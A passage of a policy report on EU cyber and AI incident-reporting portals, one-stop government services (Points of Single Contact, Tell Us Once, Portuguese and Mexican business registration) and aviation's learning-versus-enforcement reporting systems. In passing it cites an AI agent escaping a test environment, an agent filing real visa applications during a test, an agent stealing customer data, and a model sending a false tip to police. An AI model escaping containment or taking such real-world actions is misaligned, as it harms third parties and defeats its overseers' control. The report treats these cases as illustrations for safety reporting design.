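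The Council's plan also depends on every country building a good portal. Luxembourg is well prepared, because the ILR intends to use SERIMA for NIS2, critical infrastructure and GDPR reports. A country that starts from nothing may take longer, and a company with subsidiaries in both countries would have to learn two systems. However, if national portals opened at different times, researchers could compare countries that had one with countries that did not yet, which would be impossible with an EU portal that started everywhere at once.

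The Council and Parliament cannot begin negotiating until Parliament has its own position, and it has moved slowly. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that lawmakers presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 and planned to negotiate amendments after the summer. Much of the dispute concerns privacy. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on personal data and online tracking for its *Ranking* (2026).

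Talks within Parliament had paused by early December. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes the pause to divisions inside the European People's Party, the largest group. The entry point is therefore held up by a wider dispute about the package, and a delay over privacy would delay even the reporting changes that most governments and companies support.

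Parliament's research service published a briefing on the portal in March 2026. The service's briefings inform members of Parliament but do not commit them to a position, although Alston & Bird took this one as a sign of strong political commitment. The Council's decision seven months later made the Commission's version much less likely to become law, because Parliament and the Council must both agree to it.

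### The hub that finance did not build

DORA had already required the EU's financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, to study whether financial firms should report major IT incidents to a single EU hub. Their January 2025 report compared keeping the existing arrangements, sharing more data between authorities, and creating a fully centralised hub. The Commission later cited this work when it estimated the cost of its own portal.

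The EU has not built the hub. Firms still report to their usual supervisor, and a supervisor such as the CSSF automatically forwards the data to the European authorities. Those authorities can therefore compile EU-wide figures without receiving reports directly from firms.

Finance is a useful test of the argument that common rules should come first. DORA's common rules already give finance much of what the six governments want for other sectors, yet national supervisors remained the point of contact. Common rules make merging channels technically easier but also less necessary, because authorities can combine separate reports that share a format.

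### The platform that governments did accept

The same governments that rejected the Commission's portal had agreed to one for manufacturers of digital products. ENISA's platform for the Cyber Resilience Act opened on 11 September 2026 (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026). The reporting duty covers products such as baby monitors, smartwatches and computer programs (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Manufacturers must report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The final report on a flaw is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

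Suppose a French company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its smartwatch. It files one report through the French CSIRT's section of the platform. The French CSIRT and ENISA normally receive it at the same time, and the French CSIRT then shares it with the CSIRTs of the other countries where the watch is sold. If wider circulation could help attackers before a fix is ready, the French CSIRT can delay sharing the report. In exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only limited information at first.

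A manufacturer with no office in the EU must report to the CSIRT in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, that of its importer, then its distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where it has the most users. A small app developer in California might therefore need to check its download statistics before sending a warning that is due within 24 hours.

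Governments probably accepted the platform because it differs from the rejected portal. Manufacturers had no earlier EU-wide duty to report these events, so the platform did not displace established national channels. The same product is often sold in many countries, which makes a shared system more obviously useful. The national CSIRT also remains the first recipient and can control who sees the details. The Commission offered to preserve the CSIRTs' role in its own portal too, but it was asking governments to put that portal in front of channels companies already used.

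The platform has run for only three months, so it is too early to say whether it works well. Its report counts will not show the effect of merging channels, because the duty to report began on the same day. Researchers could still measure how many reports reach the wrong CSIRT, how often CSIRTs delay sharing, and how many manufacturers give up before submitting. Those figures would help test the governments' fears about complexity and security, which so far rest mostly on argument rather than data.

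### Where AI incidents would fit

The Commission's portal would not cover reports under the AI Act. One likely reason is that the Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate bill, which became the amendments of June 2026. Another is that companies have nothing to report yet under Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems. Article 73 reports will also go to different recipients, the market surveillance authorities that check whether products are safe and lawful, and many of the failures will not involve hacking.

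Both DIGITALEUROPE and the ILR want the single entry point to include AI incident reports. The ILR supervises both AI products and cyber security in Luxembourg, so it would receive both kinds of report, and it argues that including the AI Act would harmonise reporting across the EU. The Commission estimates that each added law would cost €500,000, so money would not be a serious obstacle. Agreeing on the form's questions would be harder, since questions about a network intrusion would be of little use for reporting a hiring tool that rejects qualified women.

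The six governments' objections apply only partly to AI. No national AI authority has spent years building trust by helping companies through emergencies, and few countries have AI reporting systems to protect. A developer whose hiring tool failed in 12 countries would have to report each incident in the country where it happened, possibly to 12 authorities, so a shared EU platform could save it a lot of work. The concerns about security and definitions are as strong for AI as for cyber incidents, because AI reports may contain private conversations or unfixed flaws, and specialists still disagree about which events the AI Act covers.

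Article 73 reporting is due to start for uses such as hiring in December 2027. Until then, the EU could create a platform like the one for manufacturers without taking reports away from a national authority. Once the 27 countries have set up their own AI reporting channels, their governments will have the same reasons to defend them that they now have to defend their cyber channels.

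## Did people use one-stop government portals?

Use of one-stop services varies widely. More than 400,000 people a year use a British service that tells government departments about a death, but many of the EU's portals for businesses that want to work in another country receive fewer than 50 requests a year from abroad. In Portugal and Mexico, where researchers could measure their effect, one-stop offices for registering a business brought in more firms, but mostly small ones.

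### A front page or joined-up offices

A one-stop shop lets people deal with several public bodies in one place. It may be only a shared front page for separate offices, or the offices may also exchange data. Suppose a café owner moves to a new address and has to tell the tax office, the food inspectors and the council. A shared front page gives her links to three forms. If the offices exchange data, she enters the address once and all three update their records.

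*Developing fully functional E-government* (Layne and Lee, 2001) describes four stages between these extremes. In the "catalogue" stage, a government puts information online. In the "transaction" stage, people can complete procedures online, such as renewing a licence. "Vertical integration" connects local and national systems that do the same job, so that a licence from a city also appears in the national register. "Horizontal integration" connects systems that do different jobs, such as tax and food inspection. The café owner has a true one-stop shop only at this last stage.

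The EU information point that governments chose for cyber incidents in October 2026 would be at the first stage. An AI portal that sent one report to both a medical device authority and a data protection authority would need at least some features of the fourth stage.

The model describes what governments build, which may not be what people need. *E-government maturity models*, a later paper that extends the model, proposes treating users as the key stakeholders and using technology to improve agencies' core work.

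### Three costs of dealing with the state

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Each affects a different step between seeing an AI incident and reporting it.

| Cost | What it includes | Example in AI reporting | Would a single portal reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Finding out that a service or duty exists and whether it applies | A clinic manager doesn't know whether a chatbot's wrong advice is reportable | Yes, if people can find the portal and its guidance is clear |
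| Compliance | Filling in forms, gathering documents, answering officials | The manager has to describe the event to three authorities | Yes, if one filing replaces three |
| Psychological | Stress, stigma, frustration, loss of control | An engineer dreads questions about a fault in their own work | Slightly, and it could rise if more officials read the report |

In an interview with the journalist Kalena Thomhave, Moynihan distinguishes these burdens from red tape. Red tape usually means the rules themselves, while burdens are what people experience when dealing with those rules. A portal can therefore reduce the burden without changing any rule. But the three costs all come from dealing with the state, so they don't include what may happen afterwards, such as a lawsuit from a customer who learns about the report.

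### Europe's Points of Single Contact

The EU's Services Directive, a law meant to make it easier to sell services across borders, required every country to set up "Points of Single Contact" by 28 December 2009. A Polish electrician who wanted to work in Austria, for example, would be able to find the Austrian rules and complete all the paperwork online in one place.

By the deadline, 21 of the 27 countries had set up a contact point, but many did not fully work. A 2015 study for the European Commission called their performance "mediocre". In 2016, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU policies perform, reported that the sites varied widely in quality. Some had little information in other languages or did not accept electronic signatures.

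Many businesses also did not know the contact points existed. Some sites were hard to find, and not all used the common logo the Commission had designed. National authorities and business groups wanted the Commission to promote the network more, but the Commission said it lacked the resources.

The Commission tried several remedies. It agreed a charter of good practice with governments in 2012, began legal proceedings against every member state in 2018, and helped to draw up a catalogue of good practice in 2024. The auditors then surveyed the contact points in June 2025. The European Court of Auditors (2026) reports the results in *Single market for services*:

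- Sixteen countries had one central contact point. Only those in France, Poland and Sweden met all the directive's requirements.
- In eight of the 16, businesses could not complete all the formalities through the contact point. In only six could they complete everything online.
- The other 11 countries had several contact points each, and in every one of these countries at least one fell short.

Only three of the 27 countries had fully compliant services more than 15 years after the deadline. The true number may be lower, because the contact points were reporting on themselves.

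Use was low where countries measured it. More than half of the countries with a central contact point received fewer than 50 requests a year from businesses based in other EU countries for information or help. This count excludes domestic users and foreign firms that completed their paperwork without asking for help. About a third of the countries with a central contact point kept no such count, so they could not tell whether their service was reaching the people it was for.

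The auditors found a similar pattern at SOLVIT, a free EU service that helps people and businesses when another country's authorities deny them their EU rights. Only 25 of its 3,427 cases in 2024 concerned services, compared with 17 of 2,368 ten years earlier. In a 2024 survey by Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce, businesses that faced a barrier abroad usually went to a lawyer or a chamber of commerce instead. A company whose AI system fails may also call its lawyer first, so an AI authority may need to make sure lawyers know about its reporting portal.

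The effects of poor design and low awareness are hard to separate. Firms have little reason to look for a portal where they can't complete a procedure, and when few firms use a portal, the government has little reason to improve it.

### The Single Digital Gateway

The EU also created a broader portal, the Single Digital Gateway, under a 2018 law. By the end of 2020, the portal was meant to make it easier to find information and complete official procedures online. In the auditors' 2025 survey, contact points in six countries, including Germany and Italy, could not be reached through it.

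The 2018 law also provides for a "once-only" exchange of documents, with a start date of December 2023. This would connect the offices themselves, which a shared front page does not do. If a Polish student applies to a Spanish university, for example, the university could request her school certificate directly from the Polish authorities, with her agreement.

The exchange works only where applicants can request it through an online procedure, and many procedures were still not online. A July 2024 Court of Auditors report examined the recognition of professional qualifications. According to the engineers' association EurEta, it found that most countries did not offer the online procedure that the gateway law requires and still asked for physical documents or a visit in person.

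Identity checks were another obstacle. The 2025 survey found that businesses in 13 countries could not use their national electronic identity at every contact point. The Commission planned for all member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which would let people identify themselves across borders. OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* concludes that reliable services depend on connected channels, digital identity and trusted data.

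An AI portal could avoid some of this difficulty by not requiring a verified identity. A tax office must know who is applying, but an authority can learn from an AI incident report without knowing who wrote it. Requiring verification would make the portal harder to build and might deter the witnesses who have the most to fear.

### Tell Us Once

Britain's Tell Us Once service had a narrower purpose. When someone died, relatives used to contact central and local government seven times on average to report the same death, according to Civil Service Local's *A Spotlight on Tell Us Once* (2018). With Tell Us Once, they can do it in one go:

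1. A relative registers the death, which the law requires anyway.
2. The registrar gives them a reference number.
3. They use the number online or by phone and choose which organisations to tell.
4. The service notifies those organisations, which can include the tax, passport and driving licence authorities, the local council and some public pension schemes.

In the year to spring 2018, 399,000 people used the service, which sent out 2.4 million notifications, about six per user. In 2025, 445,884 people used it in England alone, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Tell Us Once Programme* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. More than half a million people die in England each year, so most bereaved families probably use it.

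The registrar is probably one of the main reasons for this success. Relatives don't have to find the service themselves, because an official tells them about it at a meeting they must attend. The registrar has also recorded the death by then, so the other organisations can trust the notification without asking for a copy of the certificate.

The organisations benefit too. According to DWP Digital's *100% coverage, an increase in online users and award nominations* (2020), the service can notify up to 30 services and saves the government more than £20 million a year, because departments can stop payments before they overpay. This gives organisations a reason to join, which they do voluntarily. All 397 councils in England, Scotland and Wales also chose to offer the service, although full coverage took about ten years, until March 2020.

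Civil servants also monitor how long each organisation takes to open a notification after the system sends it, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Tell Us Once Programme* (2025). OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed for 36 hours, and someone might have noticed it sooner with a similar check.

The service kept a telephone line, which mattered less as people moved online. About 40% of users used the service online before the pandemic, and more than 80% did by July 2020. Online users rate it 4.6 out of 5 in the department's own surveys, though these leave out anyone who chose not to use it.

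These figures show that people use Tell Us Once, but not that it increased the number of deaths reported to the government. Registering a death was already compulsory, so the service mainly made it quicker and easier to inform other offices. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a single entry point brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

### One hour to register a firm in Portugal

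In 2005, Portugal opened one-stop offices for registering companies. Before then, founders had to visit several agencies, complete 11 procedures and 20 forms, wait 54 to 78 days and pay almost €2,000. At the new offices they could do everything in about an hour for €360.

The government lacked the resources to open all the offices at once. It began with four counties in July 2005 and had reached 144 of the country's 308 by the end of 2009. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues (2014), in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, used this gradual expansion to estimate the effect. In simplified form, they modelled the number of new firms in each county and month from 2000 to 2008 as:

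new firms per 100,000 people = season + county in that year + national industrial output + effect of an open office

The second term accounts for anything that made a county unusual in a particular year, such as a new motorway. The estimate therefore comes mainly from comparing the months just before an office opened with the months just after, in the same county. The estimate would be wrong if the government had chosen to open offices where start-ups were about to rise. This is less likely because earlier growth did not differ significantly between counties that got an office early and those that got one late.

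An open office added about 2.1 new firms a month per 100,000 people, a rise of about 17%, and employment in new firms rose by about 22%. Nationwide, the reform created roughly 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs in its first two years, an effect Branstetter and colleagues call modest but not negligible.

The study can't show how much of this came from having one office, because the government also cut the fee by more than 80%, reduced the wait from months to an hour, and offered ready-made company names and legal documents. An AI portal wouldn't reduce fees, because reporting an incident is already free.

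### Two studies of one Mexican reform

Mexico's reform came closer to only saving firms time. From 2002, towns and cities began opening offices where small firms in low-risk industries, such as clothing manufacturers and small supermarkets, could get a licence in two days instead of about 30. Health and social security inspections could wait for three months.

Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, mainly compared eligible industries with ineligible ones, such as bars and hospitals, in the same municipality to control for changes in the local economy. Using social security records from 1998 to 2006, they found that the reform raised the number of new firms each month by about 5%.

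Most of the increase came in the first 15 months. The offices may have cleared a backlog of people put off by the old procedure, or officials may have publicised the offices most at the start. A one-year study of an AI portal might therefore mistake a temporary rise for a permanent one.

The Mexican government reported that 75,168 firms had been created through the new offices by July 2006, but Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the offices caused only about 4,000 of these. Nearly all the others would have registered without the reform. An AI authority could make the same mistake by treating every report submitted through a new portal as one it would otherwise have missed.

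In *License to Sell*, Bruhn (2011) studied the same reform with data from a household employment survey, again using the fact that municipalities adopted it at different times. Bruhn also found a 5% increase, but in the total number of registered businesses instead of the monthly number of new ones. In a city with 10,000 registered businesses and 100 new ones a month, Bruhn's result would mean 500 extra businesses, while Kaplan and colleagues' would mean five extra a month, or 75 over 15 months.

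Kaplan and colleagues argue that Bruhn's estimate is too high. If the effect had stayed constant until July 2006, the 34 municipalities Bruhn studied would have had 79,818 extra firms, more than the total that had registered through the offices. They suspect that an economic slowdown put people out of work and pushed some into self-employment, and that the survey counted some unregistered businesses as registered. Their own records also leave out some firms, those with no registered employees, but they calculate that including these would probably raise their estimate only to about 7%. The smaller estimate is more convincing because it fits the government's records.

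The reform had a small effect, but it also cost little because the offices mostly used existing staff and buildings. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that its benefits were nearly six times its cost.

### The firms that easier registration added

In Portugal, the extra firms were typically small and in low-technology industries such as farming, construction and retail, and their founders had less education than those of other firms. In Mexico, the reform had no measurable effect on the creation of firms with more than ten employees.

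Branstetter and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people start a firm only if they expect to earn enough to cover the cost of registering it. Someone who expected to gain €50,000 would have registered under either Portuguese system, but someone who expected to gain €1,000 would have registered only after the cost fell from almost €2,000 to €360. Cutting the cost therefore mainly adds firms with weaker prospects.

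In Portuguese counties that opened an office, 83.3% of firms founded in the year before the opening survived for two years, compared with 80.1% of those founded in the year after. This small drop could reflect a much lower survival rate among the extra firms, those that would not have opened without the office. If 17% more firms opened, and those that would have opened anyway still survived at the old rate, only about 61% of the extra firms survived. This estimate is rough because other things may have changed in those years.

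An easier AI portal would probably also attract reports that people had thought hardly worth the trouble. Many would describe minor events, much as the link in Portuguese hospitals' computer systems mostly brought in reports of familiar drug reactions. But while founders have a strong reason to judge their own prospects well, reporters often can't tell how much their report matters. For example, a nurse who corrects an AI scribe's error may not know that nurses in 40 other hospitals have corrected the same one. An authority would miss that pattern if it discouraged minor reports to keep the average quality of reports high.

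### Reporting against your own interest

People who register a company or use Tell Us Once get something they want, whether that is a new company or fewer phone calls. A firm that reports its own AI failure may not. Suppose a bank would spend €2,000 of staff time telling several authorities that its chatbot gave customers bad advice, and a single portal would halve that cost. If the bank expects the report to lead to €500,000 in compensation claims, saving €1,000 is unlikely to change its mind. But a customer with nothing to lose might report the problem if it took five minutes instead of an hour.

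The Mexican evidence is similar. Bruhn found that owners of unregistered businesses were no more likely to register after the reform, and that the new registrations came from former employees. Unregistered owners may have been avoiding taxes, which a faster licence did not reduce. This finding is also less certain if the survey mixed up registered and unregistered businesses, as Kaplan and colleagues suspect.

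EU governments have been reluctant to use a single channel. The Services Directive requires them to notify the Commission of new national rules that could restrict foreign service firms, and a notification may invite a challenge from other countries. Since September 2013 they have sent these notifications through one shared computer system instead of by email. By June 2015 the system had carried 310 notifications, but seven of the 31 participating countries had never sent one, according to the Court of Auditors' 2016 report. Some of the seven may have had no new rules to declare. Officials in other countries complained about the workload and said the notifications they received were unclear. Ten years later, the auditors still found significant gaps.

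Governments used the same system to warn each other about service providers that might endanger health, safety or the environment. They had sent only three such alerts, one of them by mistake.

The comparison with Tell Us Once works better for AI users and for developers that already have a duty to report. A user may want a refund, a correction or an explanation, and will have more reason to use a portal that helps them get one. A developer wants proof that it met its deadline. A portal could reach both through someone who is already recording the event, as Tell Us Once does through the registrar. For example, a hospital's safety officer could give a nurse a reference number that carries the details over to the national form, and a chatbot company's support desk could do the same for a customer. The hospital might agree readily, since its safety officer already collects such reports. The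 chatbot company would be helping its customers report it to a regulator, so it might do this only if the law required it.

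## Can one channel serve both learning and enforcement?

A candid report of an AI failure can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it can also help a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured customer's lawyer build a case. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment because a manager switched off a network filter to save time. Other developers and anyone suing the company would both want to know about the filter.

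If the channels are separate, the company can describe the filter to a safety body that cannot punish it, and send the regulator only the facts the law requires. If a merged portal sends the same account to both, the company's lawyers would probably write every report with the regulator's power to punish in mind. The authorities might then receive as many reports as before but learn less from each.

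Aviation has long faced this conflict between learning and enforcement. In the United States, pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. In Denmark, the regulator may read such reports but may not use them against the pilot.

### A regulator that pilots didn't trust

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, according to a briefing by NASA (2017). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had heard about the near miss but had no way to pass the lesson on to other airlines.

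The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly. Most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions. The FAA withdrew immunity from that scheme after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned it. Participants also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of the data.

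The FAA then asked NASA, which did aviation research but had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. By 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000.

Immunity alone can't explain the rise, because the FAA's own programme had also offered a waiver. The bigger changes in 1976 were that the regulator no longer read the reports first and that the main organisations of pilots and air traffic controllers now recommended the system to their members. Eisenbraun, however, takes the rise as apparent confirmation that immunity was essential.

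### What ASRS promises, and what it doesn't

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, describes how ASRS handled a report when he was its director in the 1990s:

1. A lawyer with a background in aviation checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, ASRS sends it, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators, and tells the reporter.
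2. An analyst who knows that part of aviation reads every other report, and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. The analyst removes the names of people, companies and aircraft. ASRS posts the strip bearing the reporter's name back to them as proof of filing.
4. The anonymised report goes into a database that airlines and researchers can search. If the hazard is urgent, ASRS alerts whoever can fix it.

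The reporter gets two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" waives the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

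At 5,000 reports a year, ASRS would have received about 8,500 by the end of 1977, or roughly 70 for each case the FAA lost. The waiver was only one reason for the losses. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

After hearings, the two sides agreed on a narrower waiver. Under the terms that Reynard sets out, the FAA waives a fine or suspension only if:

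- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA may still investigate and record the violation. The original waiver also covered everyone involved in an event once one of them reported it, but the new one covers only the person who files.

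The number of reports kept growing after the waiver was weakened, though some people had predicted that the change would ruin the system. ASRS was receiving 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and Wei and Heim put the total since ASRS began at more than two million. A protected channel can therefore survive firm limits on who is protected, at least once reporters trust the people who receive the reports.

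### Many reports, but no rates

Reports grew sixfold partly because air traffic grew, more people learned about the system, and after 1979 two pilots who made a mistake together each had to file to protect themselves. ASRS receives only the reports people choose to send, so its totals do not measure how often mistakes occur or how dangerous flying is.

The reports are also a biased sample. The waiver gives people most reason to report mistakes for which they could lose their licence, and little reason to report hazards for which nobody would blame them. Pilots and controllers sent similar numbers of reports in the late 1970s, but by 1997 most came from pilots, so a change in the reported causes could partly reflect who was reporting. Analysts may not check a report with anyone else, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says each report gives the reporter's "subjective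 perspective".

Bond argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems. But for some hazards, a few credible reports are enough to justify action. One moonless night, a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot towards mountains at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot survived and reported it to ASRS, which had already received a similar report. NASA alerted the FAA, and the FAA changed its procedures there.

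AI developers and regulators could use a protected channel in the same way, to discover unexpected kinds of failure, but they would need another source for failure rates. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation because the government collects accident records and knows how safe flying is per mile. Airlines must supply those records, and ASRS excludes accidents.

### Denmark's law

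Danish pilots used to report to their regulator without legal protection. In 1997 the regulator had to disclose the contents of these reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. The new law made reporting compulsory, banned the regulator from disclosing reports, and protected reporters from prosecution based on what they had filed. It also made breaching confidentiality a punishable offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75% in reports about flight operations in the first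 two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year over the period to March 2007.

The 75% increase after the reform may not have returned reporting to its 1996 level. If reporting had stayed at half that level until the reform, the increase would have brought it to only 88%. Reporting also became compulsory on the day that protection began, so the two effects can't be separated using these figures. The earlier fall is better evidence about merging channels, because the main change Christensen describes in 1997 was who could read the reports.

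The Danish counts have the same weakness as the American ones. Reports of private aircraft straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, and then fell to nine by 2006. Christensen sees gradual improvement, but the campaign may also have prompted people to report more at first. Christensen lists bias in reporting among the system's potential weaknesses.

Denmark nevertheless showed that a regulator can receive protected reports itself, provided that the law restricts how it uses them. A 2003 EU directive called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive aviation reporting in every member state.

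### Why few systems pursue both aims

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The table shows how those choices might differ between an AI channel built for learning and one built for accountability.

| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
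|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent similar failures | Hold someone responsible for past harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Workers and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, users and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mostly safety failures, whose lessons are easiest to share | Any failure that a law covers, including violations of rights |
| How far the risk went | Near misses and minor harm | Serious harm |
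| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory for companies |
| Anonymity | Anonymous or confidential | Open, or confidential to the regulator |
| What happens next | Shared lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and enforcement are rare, because the two aims tend to favour opposite choices. They suggest that a government wanting both may need several systems. Aviation, the industry that AI reformers most often hold up as a model, works this way in the United States. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 voluntary programmes at 262 operators in addition to ASRS, covering groups such as mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers.

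A neutral recipient does not guarantee success either. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since the developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Several aviation programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

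Anonymising reports would also be harder in AI. A report about an unnamed pilot could describe any of thousands of people, but only a few companies train the most powerful models. A report that an agent had filed real visa applications during a test would identify the developer to anyone who followed the news. ASRS also removed the make and model of aircraft, at the request of aviation organisations. If AI reports left out the model's name and version, other users could not tell whether the same fault affected the model they used.

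### The case for a single mandatory system

Supporters of accountability can point to evidence that reporting to an enforcer changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

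A protected channel may create a loophole. An AI developer could copy the airline with the blank forms and file a vague near-miss report whenever an agent behaved oddly. If one of those agents turned out to have stolen customers' data, the company could argue that it had already reported the matter and deserved protection. The public might never learn of the theft if the law also kept the report secret.

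A single mandatory system would prevent this because serious failures could be reported in only one place. It would also be simpler for reporters, who might otherwise lose protection by choosing the wrong channel. But a company can obey the law with a report that contains very little detail. Reynard warned that mandatory systems may collect more reports, but that these tend to be superficial when reporters are unsure how the authorities will use them.

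### What lawyers tell breached companies not to write down

In cyber security, fear of lawsuits affects reports before anyone files them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. American companies often have a lawyer run the investigation of a breach, hoping to keep its findings out of court through privilege, which protects confidential legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit.

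None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers also told investigators not to recommend security improvements, and often refused to give regulators, police or insurers anything in writing. Interviews cannot show how common these practices are across all companies, but the study included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

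Courts have made lawyers more cautious. In 2020 a federal court refused to protect an investigator's report on a breach at Capital One, partly because the bank was already paying the investigator before the breach, as Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* explains. Companies can also forfeit protection by giving incident reports to regulators, insurers or the police, according to legal guidance on JD Supra.

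Each extra recipient of a report filed through an AI portal could therefore increase the developer's legal risk. A developer might be willing to explain a failure to one agency by phone but refuse to put the same explanation on a form that goes to six agencies. Adding questions to the form would not help if the company's lawyer had kept staff from writing down the answers.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the response to an incident without requiring a lawyer to run it. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The protection would not cover security measures from before the incident, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). In the example of the escaped agent, the company could freely discuss how to prevent another escape but could not hide the manager's earlier decision to switch off the filter.

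### CIRCIA's protection has a gap where reports merge

CIRCIA is meant to protect reports of cyber incidents without protecting the conduct they describe. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use a CIRCIA report, or any document a company created solely to prepare one, as evidence in court. Submitting a report does not waive privilege either. But the company's original logs and emails were not created for the report, so the evidence rule does not protect them.

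The law also bars federal, state and local authorities from using information learned solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The U.S. Code makes an exception for any authority that expressly lets companies meet that authority's reporting requirement by reporting to CISA.

Suppose a bank must report a breach to both CISA and a banking regulator. If it files twice, the regulator cannot use details that appear only in the CISA report. If the regulator agrees to accept the CISA report instead, the bank saves a filing but loses that protection. This exception is reasonable, because without it a regulator would give up its powers by accepting the shared report. But it gives companies a reason to file separately, especially if CISA asks more probing questions.

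CIRCIA would protect few reports of AI near misses. Its definition of a cyber incident in the U.S. Code (2022) excludes events that put a system in imminent danger but do not harm its security. Many AI incidents would also fall outside this definition. For example, the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia's police compromised no computer system, so a report about it would probably not be protected.

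### GovAI's proposals

In a September 2026 brief, GovAI calls for both more compulsion and more protection. It wants developers to report near misses as well as incidents, including those during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would trigger an independent investigation, which EU law does not currently require. Developers would have to keep specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and plan how to fix each failure. Authorities would check that they had done so and share the lessons across the industry.

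The brief also recommends piloting safe harbours, which shield reporters from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports. These pilots matter most for near misses. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it did no harm. If GovAI's reporting duty took effect without a safe harbour, developers would have a reason to define near misses as narrowly as possible.

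With a duty to keep data, a safe harbour would hinder enforcement less. A regulator that cannot use a company's report needs other evidence, such as the agent's logs, which the company would have to keep. Independent investigators could collect that evidence without having to decide who was at fault. American accident investigators have no regulatory power, and they let outside parties take part, so companies have a reason to cooperate: they learn what happened. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar independent agency for AI.

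### Designs that could combine the two

The table compares four ways of encouraging candour while preserving some accountability.

| Design | How it would work | What remains for enforcement | Main problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entrance, separate streams | The portal sends basic facts to the regulator and the company's analysis to a protected store | The basic facts, and evidence from other sources | The company must believe that the streams stay separate |
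| Neutral recipient | A body without regulatory power receives reports and removes names | Accidents, crimes and independent evidence | Few developers, so their reports are easy to recognise |
| Immunity for prompt reports | The regulator waives some penalties if the report arrives in time | Serious, deliberate and repeated violations | Many AI incidents go unnoticed for weeks |
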